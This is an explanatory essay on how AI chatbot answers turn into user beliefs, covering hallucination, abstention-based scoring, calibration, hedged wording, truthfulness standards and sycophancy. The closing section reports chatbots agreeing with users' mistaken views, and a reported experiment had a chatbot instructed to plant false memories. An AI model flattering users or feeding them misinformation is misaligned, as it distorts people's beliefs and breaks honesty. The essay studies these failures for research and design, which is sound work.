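# Designing AI systems that inform people without distorting what they believe

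## How an AI system's answer becomes a person's belief

People now ask AI systems many of their questions about the world. Most of these systems are chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. They can leave users with a false belief, or with more confidence in a true one than the evidence allows, even when neither the company nor the user intends it. Any change in belief or confidence that the evidence does not warrant is called belief distortion. Proposals for preventing it include training methods, warning labels, changes to the way chatbots converse, and laws. These act at different points between the system's answer and the user's belief, and most rely on assumptions about how people take in what they read. Psychologists have tested several of these assumptions, with mixed results.

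### Three aims that can conflict

Protecting people's access to truth can mean helping them believe what is accurate. It can also mean protecting their epistemic autonomy, the ability to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning. Society also has an interest that no single user has in keeping its knowledge varied, so that if the usual idea fails, somebody still holds the neglected alternative.

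Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot what killed the dinosaurs. Most specialists name the asteroid that struck what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago, while a minority give a large part to volcanic eruptions in India. A short reply naming the asteroid is best for accuracy, because nearly every pupil who reads it will then hold the better-supported view. But a pupil who gets that reply has not weighed the evidence and could not say what would change her mind. A reply that described the crater, the layer of debris and the dates of the eruptions would let her reason about the cause, though some pupils would decide it was the volcanoes. And if ten million pupils all receive the short reply, only specialists will still hold the volcanic hypothesis. No reply is best for accuracy, reasoning and diversity of views at once, so a designer has to choose among them. The short reply will score well on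 a test that measures only accuracy, despite its drawbacks on the other two.

### Four steps from answer to belief

An AI system's answer to a pupil goes through four steps. The system generates the answer and then presents it to her. She believes or rejects it, and then she passes it on.

Generation is the work of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe how these models break an enormous body of human writing into words and estimate how probable long sequences of them are. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

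P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "the dinosaurs died out because of", the words "an asteroid" are likely because so many people have written them there. This procedure does not check the sentence against geological evidence. Farrell and colleagues conclude that such models tend to be most accurate about whatever is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare or new. The model is therefore fairly likely to answer the pupil's question correctly. It is more likely to be wrong about an obscure fossil bed, but its answer will read just as smoothly.

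After this first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, turns it into an assistant. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the well-rated ones more probable. Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Raters like correct answers when they can recognise them, but they may also like brisk, confident or agreeable ones, and the training does not separate these reasons for a high rating. Rewarding agreement produces sycophancy, a tendency to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question arrives so that the model can answer from them and depend less on what it absorbed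 in training.

The presentation of an answer covers its wording, any expression of doubt, links to sources, and how far the system looks and acts like a conversation partner. If a pupil asks what killed the dinosaurs, the system can give the same guess as "an asteroid" or as "most specialists think an asteroid", and these warrant different degrees of confidence. If it adds that no scientist disagrees, it distorts her belief by overstating the consensus, even though the asteroid is the right answer.

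A user may accept or reject a claim that an AI system makes. Uptake is the share of a system's claims that users come to believe, and high uptake is good only to the extent that the claims are true. Discernment is a more useful measure. It is the difference between how much people accept true claims and how much they accept false ones. A design that makes users doubt everything equally lowers uptake without changing discernment.

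Finally, she repeats the answer to the class or in an essay that ends up online. Developers train models on web text, which increasingly includes chatbots' output, so an error can reappear in a later model with more apparent support than before.

### The argument that chatbots distort belief more than people do

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some people were arguing from psychology that the third of these steps, the moment of belief, was cause for alarm. They argued that people learn more readily from speakers who seem confident and knowledgeable, as chatbots do. Repetition also strengthens belief, and people would meet the same error more often because companies were building the same few models into search engines and phones. People ask questions when they are uncertain, which is when others can most easily influence them, and an answer ends the curiosity that would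 have made them weigh later evidence. They concluded that a false answer from a chatbot does more harm than the same mistake from a neighbour, and that fixing the chatbot later does not correct the beliefs of people who have already asked it.

That conclusion is an argument against the common industry practice of releasing a system and fixing its faults as users report them. It also led to a call for audits that measure how knowledgeable users think a system is, as well as how often it errs. But the premises are not equally well supported, and researchers have tested only some of them with an actual chatbot.

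### Speakers who seem to know

The evidence that confident speakers teach better comes largely from young children learning words. In a 2001 experiment, Sabbagh and Baldwin found that children learned better from a speaker who claimed to know the subject than from one who did not. *24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* reviews earlier work and lists ignorance, uncertainty, past mistakes and disagreement with the majority among the cues that make preschoolers less willing to accept a speaker's words. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* found that four- and five-year-olds learning a new word relied on how confident the speaker seemed at that moment, while younger children did not use this cue systematically.

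Extending the argument from children's word learning to chatbots requires a further claim about how people signal doubt. In conversation, people say "I think", hesitate, stumble and correct themselves, and listeners give less weight to what they say as a result. According to the argument, generative models did none of this and had no means of doing it, so a model would mislead people more than a person with the same error rate would. That was broadly fair for the chatbots of 2023, but current chatbots can hedge, decline to answer, give a percentage when the user asks for one, and show the documents behind a claim. Hedging at random is little better than not hedging, and it is still unclear whether the doubt chatbots express matches their actual error rate.

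A related claim is that people readily see minds where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, viewers attributed intentions to simple animated shapes. On this view, users who take a chatbot for a knowing agent will believe what it tells them faster and more firmly.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with a chatbot, though its aim was different. Earlier work had found that conversation with an AI system could lower belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers wanted to know whether the effect depended on people knowing they were talking to a machine. They asked 955 people for a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds, using facts and evidence. The researchers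 told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Separately, they had the model write in a humanlike tone for some and a neutral tone for others.

On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 10 points among the conspiracy believers and by 5 points among the rest. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. This null result looks solid, since a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the data, favoured the model without label or tone effects by roughly 518,000 to one. The deception also worked on many participants. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% described their partner in words that clearly showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the messages persuaded people regardless of who they thought had written them.

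A newer experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and predicted that people would give way more easily to an AI than to a person. Instead, people gave way less easily to the AI.

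| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 955 | 554 |
| Beliefs | Any conspiracy theory, or another belief that experts reject | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| What people thought they faced | An AI or an "expert" | An AI, or a communication student, journalist or trainee social worker |
| Effect of the label | None detected | Confidence fell about 6 points further under the human label |
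| Comparison group without debunking | No | Yes |

Confidence fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by nearly twice as much under the human label. In a control group that chatted with the model about experiences with the fire department, confidence rose by less than a point. This result also supports the earlier study, in which every participant had the debunking conversation, because it suggests that ratings don't fall simply because people are asked twice.

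Ballot and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the two studies disagree. People may pay more attention to who is speaking when the topic is health, because it is closer to their own interests. Opinions of chatbots may also have worsened between the two rounds of data collection. Finally, the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained under the human label may have been more trusting. The excluded participants resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, which is limited evidence against this third explanation, but nobody measured how trusting participants were. Boissin's team kept the doubters in their main analysis and still found no effect of the label when they took them out.

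Either way, the content of the messages accounts for much of the change, since belief fell under every label. Neither study gives much support to the idea that people defer to a chatbot because it seems knowledgeable. Calling it an expert added nothing in the first study. In the second, labelling the source as a student or a trainee social worker, neither of them an authority on viruses, worked better than labelling it as an AI. The statistical analysis attributed this advantage to participants seeing the supposed human as less biased. How much agency people saw in the chatbot had no detectable relation to how far they changed their minds (a rank correlation of 0.02). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* is consistent with the finding about bias. Participants in its stronger treatment were less likely to call the model persuasive after talking to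 it, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly.

In all three experiments, unlike in everyday use, the chatbot argued against something, so its partner had reason to be on guard. A pupil who types in a question has no position to defend, and how knowledgeable the chatbot seems may influence her much more. These experiments could not have detected this.

### What repetition does

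The repetition premise has the best evidence, but almost none of that evidence involves AI. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted people in the United States five trivia statements a day for 15 days and asked them to reply with how interesting each one was. Some statements were true and others were false (for example, "Lima is the capital of Chile"), and participants knew to expect both. By the end, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The 435 people in the analysis then rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

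Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of views, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from one view to two raised ratings roughly as much as going from eight to sixteen. The first few repetitions had the most effect, but ratings kept rising throughout the range tested. Spreading the messages over two weeks or bunching them just before the test made no detectable difference. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested up to 27 repetitions and also found that perceived truth kept rising.

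The participants rated true statements almost a full point higher than false ones, but repetition raised the ratings of both by the same amount. A chatbot that repeats its claims therefore makes users more inclined to believe them, right or wrong, without helping users tell which are right.

Fazio's team used facts that most people do not know, so their experiment alone cannot show that repetition overrides knowledge. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier findings that repetition makes a statement seem truer even when it contradicts what people already know, when it is highly implausible, and after a delay of up to a month.

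The closest experiment with AI tested memory. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article and then, after a short break, read an AI-written summary of it, discuss it with GPT-4o, or do neither. The AI kept to the facts for some people and included falsehoods for others. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked with the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details and the fewest true ones, while a misleading summary did not differ reliably from no summary. So the conversational form seems to matter. But the researchers had told the chatbot to mislead, they tested memory immediately, each group had only 36 people, and the conditions did not vary how often a false detail came up. A more informative experiment would have a chatbot repeat an ordinary error over two weeks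 of unrelated questions.

There is reason to expect the effect to carry over to chatbots, because it does not seem to depend on the kind of source or subject. Chatbots can also make one source look like several. If a pupil hears the same wrong date from her assistant, from a search summary and from a friend who asked the same assistant, she may reasonably think that she has three sources when she has only one.

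### Curiosity, and whether correction comes too late

The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least support. That premise combines the claim that people are open while they are uncertain with the claim that getting an answer, right or wrong, ends that openness.

The long-standing "information gap" theory, which *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* summarises, makes this plausible. It holds that curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what she knows and what she wants to know. On this account, an answer that fills the gap also removes her motive to search, whether or not the answer is true.

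In one of the experiments behind the premise, 87 people guessed the answers to 100 trivia questions, rated how close they thought they had come and how curious they were, and then saw the right answer for five seconds. Later they took a surprise test. Curiosity rose with how close people *believed* they were (a correlation of 0.23) but was barely related to how close independent raters judged them to be (0.09). The more curious people were about a question, the more likely they were to remember its answer, even after the analysis controlled for what they already knew. This supports the first claim, that a curious person learns well. It doesn't test the second, because every answer shown was correct and nobody had to unlearn one.

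*Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018) examines what makes people feel sure. In the first experiment, 552 people tried to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy", which followed a hidden rule about the colour, shape and size of objects. On each of 24 trials they said whether an object was daxxy, learned whether they were right, and reported whether they were certain what the word meant. The researchers also built an ideal learner, a mathematical model that calculates how probable each possible rule is given everything shown so far. The model predicted people's accuracy fairly well, but the best single predictor of their certainty was how many of their last five answers had been right. Martí told ZME Science that people could get the first 19 wrong in a row, get the last five right, and feel very confident.

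The finding gives a slightly different reason to worry about chatbots than the argument does. If certainty follows recent feedback more than evidence, a system that keeps telling its user she is on the right track can make her surer without giving her any new evidence. This is an extrapolation, because the feedback in the experiment was accurate and did not come from a conversational partner. As in the trivia experiment, participants also never received a correction after they had settled on an answer.

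The missing experiment would give some chatbot users a false answer to their question, correct it a few minutes or a week later, and test whether they accept the correction less readily than people who never asked. Recent student research measured confidence instead. In two experiments completed in spring 2026, one with 223 undergraduates and one with 290 online participants, half looked up answers with ChatGPT and half thought about the questions unaided. The ChatGPT users were then less confident that they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions, whereas earlier research on internet search had found overconfidence. Users who feel less able may keep looking or may go back to the chatbot, and lower confidence alone does not show which they will do.

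The conspiracy experiments show that settled beliefs can change. Boissin's team kept only people who were at least 50% confident in their belief, and two rounds of argument still lowered their confidence. In the COVID-19 study, 12% of those who debated an openly labelled AI went from belief to doubt, against fewer than 1% of the control group. But most of the changes were partial, and they happened only because researchers presented the counterargument to people who had agreed to hear it. Someone who already has an answer is not looking for another, so a company that corrects its model in June does not help the people who asked in May unless it finds a way to tell them.

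## Accurate answers and honest statements of confidence

Corrections seldom reach people who have already received a wrong answer, so many proposals focus on improving the answer itself. Developers can try to make a system right more often and to make it express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Both are difficult because the usual ways of training and testing language models reward confident guesses, and users do not always interpret expressions of doubt as the designer intended.

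### Why models state falsehoods fluently

In May 2025, researchers including Adam Kalai of OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains them as ordinary statistical errors.

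Their account begins with the first stage of training. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model can reproduce Einstein's birthday because many pages mention it, but those pages don't help it work out the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary.

The researchers make this precise by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that

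error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and because training tends to shrink δ. A model with no information about someone's birthday gives all 365 dates the same probability. No date passes the cut-off, so the model rejects true and false statements alike and gets half the test wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, and such a model does write a wrong date nearly every time.

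A second result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When many facts appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

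The model's probabilities, spread over many dates, contain the doubt, but the reader sees only one date, in the same form as Einstein's.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

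Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on the definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible question. But Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never state a falsehood if it used a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a program would be a poor assistant, however. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that no model will answer everything correctly, because some questions are unanswerable, but that any model can abstain.

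Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say when it doesn't know. One obstacle is that raters like confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues put more weight on the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as either right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit for abstaining.

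*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. o4-mini still scores slightly higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure.

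This shows what the tests reward, but nobody in this debate has measured how closely developers follow that reward. A company that worries about its reputation has its own reasons to prefer GPT-5-mini.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose borrows from school exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses and states in the question. If p is the probability that an answer is right, then answering earns on average

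p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). The table shows the average score for two levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
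| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which a model always does better to answer than to say it doesn't know. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes, since a false statement about how many people a lift can carry matters more than a garbled acronym. Testers cannot determine the stakes of every question, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold openly and scoring models at several. They also want to build this into the established tests, because developers compete on those, whereas specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

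Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on four leading models from late 2025. They first added a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The share of wrong answers in the table is each model's accuracy minus its score with an error penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Right, with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong, with safeguard |
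|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude's errors and about two-thirds of everyone else's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would throw it out. Once the question itself stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the instructions were always to guess, and the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead.)

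The same experiment showed considerable overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone includes a confidence threshold in a question outside a test. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore describes a test that sends commercial products plain questions and applies the penalty for errors afterwards. Each error loses 4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. A buyer would want to know both how readily a product abstains as sold, which this test measures, and whether a model can adjust when told the stakes, which the version that states the threshold measures.

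A stated threshold is only useful if the model follows it. An early attempt to train one model to do this failed, and the model made about as many errors whatever threshold the question contained. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training method rescales scores. The method generates a group of answers to one question, scores them, divides the scores by their spread, and then makes the above-average answers more probable. If a group contains one wrong answer and three abstentions, the scores after division are the same whether the penalty for the error is 1 point or 9 (about −1.7 for the error and +0.6 for each abstention), so the model gets no signal about the size of the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, and the signal disappeared from nearly all of them.

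He and colleagues dropped the division. Very large penalties could then outweigh everything else, so they also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds during training. This worked on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Across eight tests, as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold therefore did control the model's behavior, with little loss of general ability, but the model still fell short of the instruction, because a user who asks for 90% reliability gets about 81%.

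### Retrieval and citation

A system that can look things up has less need to guess. Retrieval adds the passages it finds to the text the model continues from, so the model can give a birthday that appears in only one obituary, provided the search finds that obituary. Citations are another safeguard, because a link lets the user check a claim without trusting the system.

Each step can fail. The search may return nothing useful, and a model that has learned to guess will then guess. The search may also return an outdated page. The model may misstate a good page, or link to one that does not contain the claim. For a reader who never opens the link, a link to the wrong page is worse than no link.

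For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists judged AI assistants' answers to questions about current events. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the study covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of these, 81% had some fault and 45% had a significant one. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, the significant faults included seriously wrong sourcing in 31% of answers and invented or outdated details in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant faults in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

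So the citations, which should guard against factual errors, had problems more often than the facts did. The 31% covers missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how often a link fails to support the claim beside it. A designer who wanted to fix citations would need separate figures for each problem, because readers can see that a link is missing but can't tell at a glance that one is wrong.

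On the BBC's own questions, EBU and BBC found that the share of the products' answers with significant faults had dropped from 51% in the earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37%. Companies have since replaced their models, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how the products perform today, and paid versions may have done better even then. The judges also had a stake in the results, because they worked for news organisations, and the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information. A misattributed quotation is an error whoever judges it, but this stake may have affected where the judges drew the line between a small fault and a significant one.

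### Calibration

No safeguard removes every error, so it helps if a system can state its confidence in an answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts an 80% chance.

*CalibraRL* (2026) describes a common measure, expected calibration error. Sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the answers. Suppose a system answers 100 questions:

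| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 points. This system is overconfident, and its "90%" answers are no more likely to be right than its "80%" ones.

A system can have a low calibration error without helping users tell its good answers from its bad ones. The imaginary system was right 68 times out of 100, so its error would have been zero if it had attached "68% sure" to every answer. Its users would then know how far to trust it in general, but they would be no more discerning about individual answers. The measure also ignores abstentions, so a system can do well by answering only easy questions. The figure therefore means little without the share of questions answered.

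Language models seem capable of good calibration. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning. Developers have changed their methods since GPT-4's release in 2023, but the overconfidence of the four models on SimpleQA suggests that the problem has persisted.

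A system can express its confidence without quoting percentages. Few people would want to read "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which the researchers invented to show how odd it would sound. They suggest that a model give the most useful answer of which it is at least t confident. A model that cannot reach that level for "30 September" might still reach it for "sometime in autumn". An auditor can test this by checking whether accuracy rises with t, without having to interpret a phrase like "fairly sure".

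### How people read expressions of confidence

A well-calibrated system can still distort what its users believe. If it writes "probably" when it is 70% likely to be right, and a user reads "probably" as near certainty, the user will be overconfident. Designers therefore have to study how users interpret the system's wording as well as whether the system is calibrated.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that varied the wording of AI answers and measured how beliefs changed. The analysis included 304 adults in the United States. Each person saw 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much they believed or agreed with each statement, read an AI's reply, and then rated the statement again.

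Some replies hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some used words such as "undoubtedly", and some did neither. The replies were also either short, with one source and one fact, or detailed, with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics.

Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average after hedged replies, 13.2 after assertive ones and 15.6 after neutral ones. Adding detail increased the shift by nearly 4 points. Compared with hedged wording, neutral wording also made people more likely to change sides, but assertive wording did not. People who began with weak beliefs moved furthest. The neutral style, the most persuasive of the three, was what the model produced without any instruction about confidence.

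More hedging by chatbots could leave people less well informed. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, though participants did not know this, and its replies raised the share of correct judgements from 63% to 80%. If tone had a similar effect for facts and opinions, hedging kept some people from the correct answer and moved others away from it. People moved against the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after a hedged reply and 17.6% after a neutral one.

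Other trials reviewed by Wu and colleagues show the benefit of expressing uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found that a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less likely to rely on an AI's incorrect suggestions. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more likely to check for themselves after "I'm not sure", which also supports their ability to judge.

These results are consistent with each other if a hedge makes people less likely to believe an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a system hedges 100 answers and each hedge lowers the chance that someone believes the answer by 10 percentage points. If 80 of the answers are right, the hedges prevent eight true beliefs and two false ones. If only 20 are right, they prevent two true beliefs and eight false ones. Hedging therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that the system can pick out its weaker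 answers. Wu and colleagues attached hedges only to correct answers, so their experiment cannot show how people respond when the doubt expressed matches the chance of error.

The detailed replies had more sources, facts and statistics, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the sources contributed. But a reference probably makes people more likely to believe a claim, even if the cited page doesn't support it, and poor sourcing was the most common serious fault in the broadcasters' audit. A designer who adds citations without checking them may make a system more believable without making it more accurate.

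People also judge reliability by whether they like the message. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors. Those who received favourable predictions rated them as more valid and reliable than those who received unfavourable ones did. Readers may give more weight to a calibrated "70% sure" when the news is good.

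### Truthfulness standards, and who decides what is false

All of these safeguards depend on developers choosing to use them. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed making truthfulness a standard that AI systems must meet. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that they could have recognised as too likely to be false, and institutions would check the systems before and after release. A system that invented a stranger's birthday would clearly breach the standard, but one that made a reasonable mistake would not.

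Any such standard needs someone to say what is false. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues that designers who build AI to resist misinformation face a vicious circle. They must know that their method of selecting false claims is reliable to know that the selected claims are false, but they must know that those claims are false to know that the method is reliable. Unless they have independent knowledge of one, they cannot establish either.

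The paper gives several reasons why deferring to experts doesn't settle the matter. Fallible people are rarely unanimous. Some experts go along with a consensus for practical reasons despite their doubts, so agreement is not always a sign of truth. Consensus also changes. The philosopher Peter Vickers has collected 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, such as that the Sun is a star, but people seldom need an AI system to settle those. Someone still has to choose which experts to defer to on disputed questions.

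True statements can mislead too. The paper's example is the phrase "killer vaccine". European regulators had received reports of about one death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but these were deaths after vaccination, not necessarily deaths caused by it. A rule against falsehood would allow an answer to give the number without this context, so such one-sided answers need a different remedy.

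The circularity objection is much weaker when someone can check the answer independently, as with a birthday recorded on a birth certificate or a forecast of rain for tomorrow. SimpleQA works because its questions have answers that can be checked, and the abstention rule also needs an answer key. Designers can therefore measure false statements on a large class of questions without claiming special authority over truth. The objection is stronger for contested questions. If designers marked "an asteroid" as the only right answer to what killed the dinosaurs, they would be taking a side in a scientific dispute. Good calibration on birthdays gives some reason to expect good calibration elsewhere, but nobody can confirm it on a question whose answer is still open.

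The paper's main target is also systems that delete or demote what other people write, which are more intrusive than a chatbot that declines to answer. Deleting a post by mistake silences the person who wrote it, whereas a user who is wrongly told "I don't know" has to look elsewhere.

One reply to the objection is that standards can govern sources and procedures without dictating verdicts. A standard could require a system to link each claim to a page that contains it, separate opinion from fact, and decline to answer when its confidence is below a published level. The broadcasters' audit judged answers partly on such grounds. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the audit came with a toolkit setting out what makes a good answer to a news question. An auditor can check whether an article contains a claim without judging whether the article is right.

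The reply works for that one check. But a system that faithfully cites a bad source would pass, so somebody has to decide which sources are acceptable. The natural way is to ask which have been right before, which reintroduces the circularity in the choice of sources. The paper finds a similar difficulty with general measures of good science. Requiring results to be replicable, for instance, can devalue careful work that suits a particular purpose or a small budget. A short list of approved sources would also reduce the variety of what people read.

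The paper favors public argument among the many people who carry knowledge from experts to the public, with AI as one more voice among them. It notes that designers can test only a tiny sample of an AI system's decisions, so public argument has to find the other mistakes. Procedural standards could help, since critics can challenge a source only if the system names it. But public argument can correct a mistake only if someone notices it. A false claim about vaccines will meet plenty of critics, while an invented detail about an obscure fossil bed may never reach anyone who could correct it. In cases like that, a system that abstains does more good than public argument.

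## Systems that agree with their users

Chatbots tend to lean towards opinions their users have already expressed, so some of their errors depend on who is asking, unlike an invented birthday, which misleads everyone in much the same way. A chatbot will probably say yes to someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and may also say yes to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. This sycophancy can distort belief even if every sentence in the reply is true, because a system can agree with a person just by choosing which truths to mention. Tests that only mark answers to neutrally worded questions will miss it.

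### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Suppose a rater in post-training compares two replies to a mistaken opinion, one that corrects it and one that goes along with it. A rater who knows the subject will prefer the correction, but one who doesn't has little to judge by except which reply is more pleasant. Over many comparisons, the model therefore learns to agree, presumably most of all on questions that raters could not check. Customers also encourage agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often approve of agreeable replies and engage more with agreeable chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of concerns that the model had become more sycophantic.

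Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it. A program trained to produce likely continuations may also tend to stay consistent with what the user has just written. If so, better ratings would reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

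Studies have found high rates of sycophancy, but they measure different behaviours. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, added remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions, where X was a wrong answer. Models from seven families went along with the error 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but only 14.7% of cases involved a model giving up a right answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

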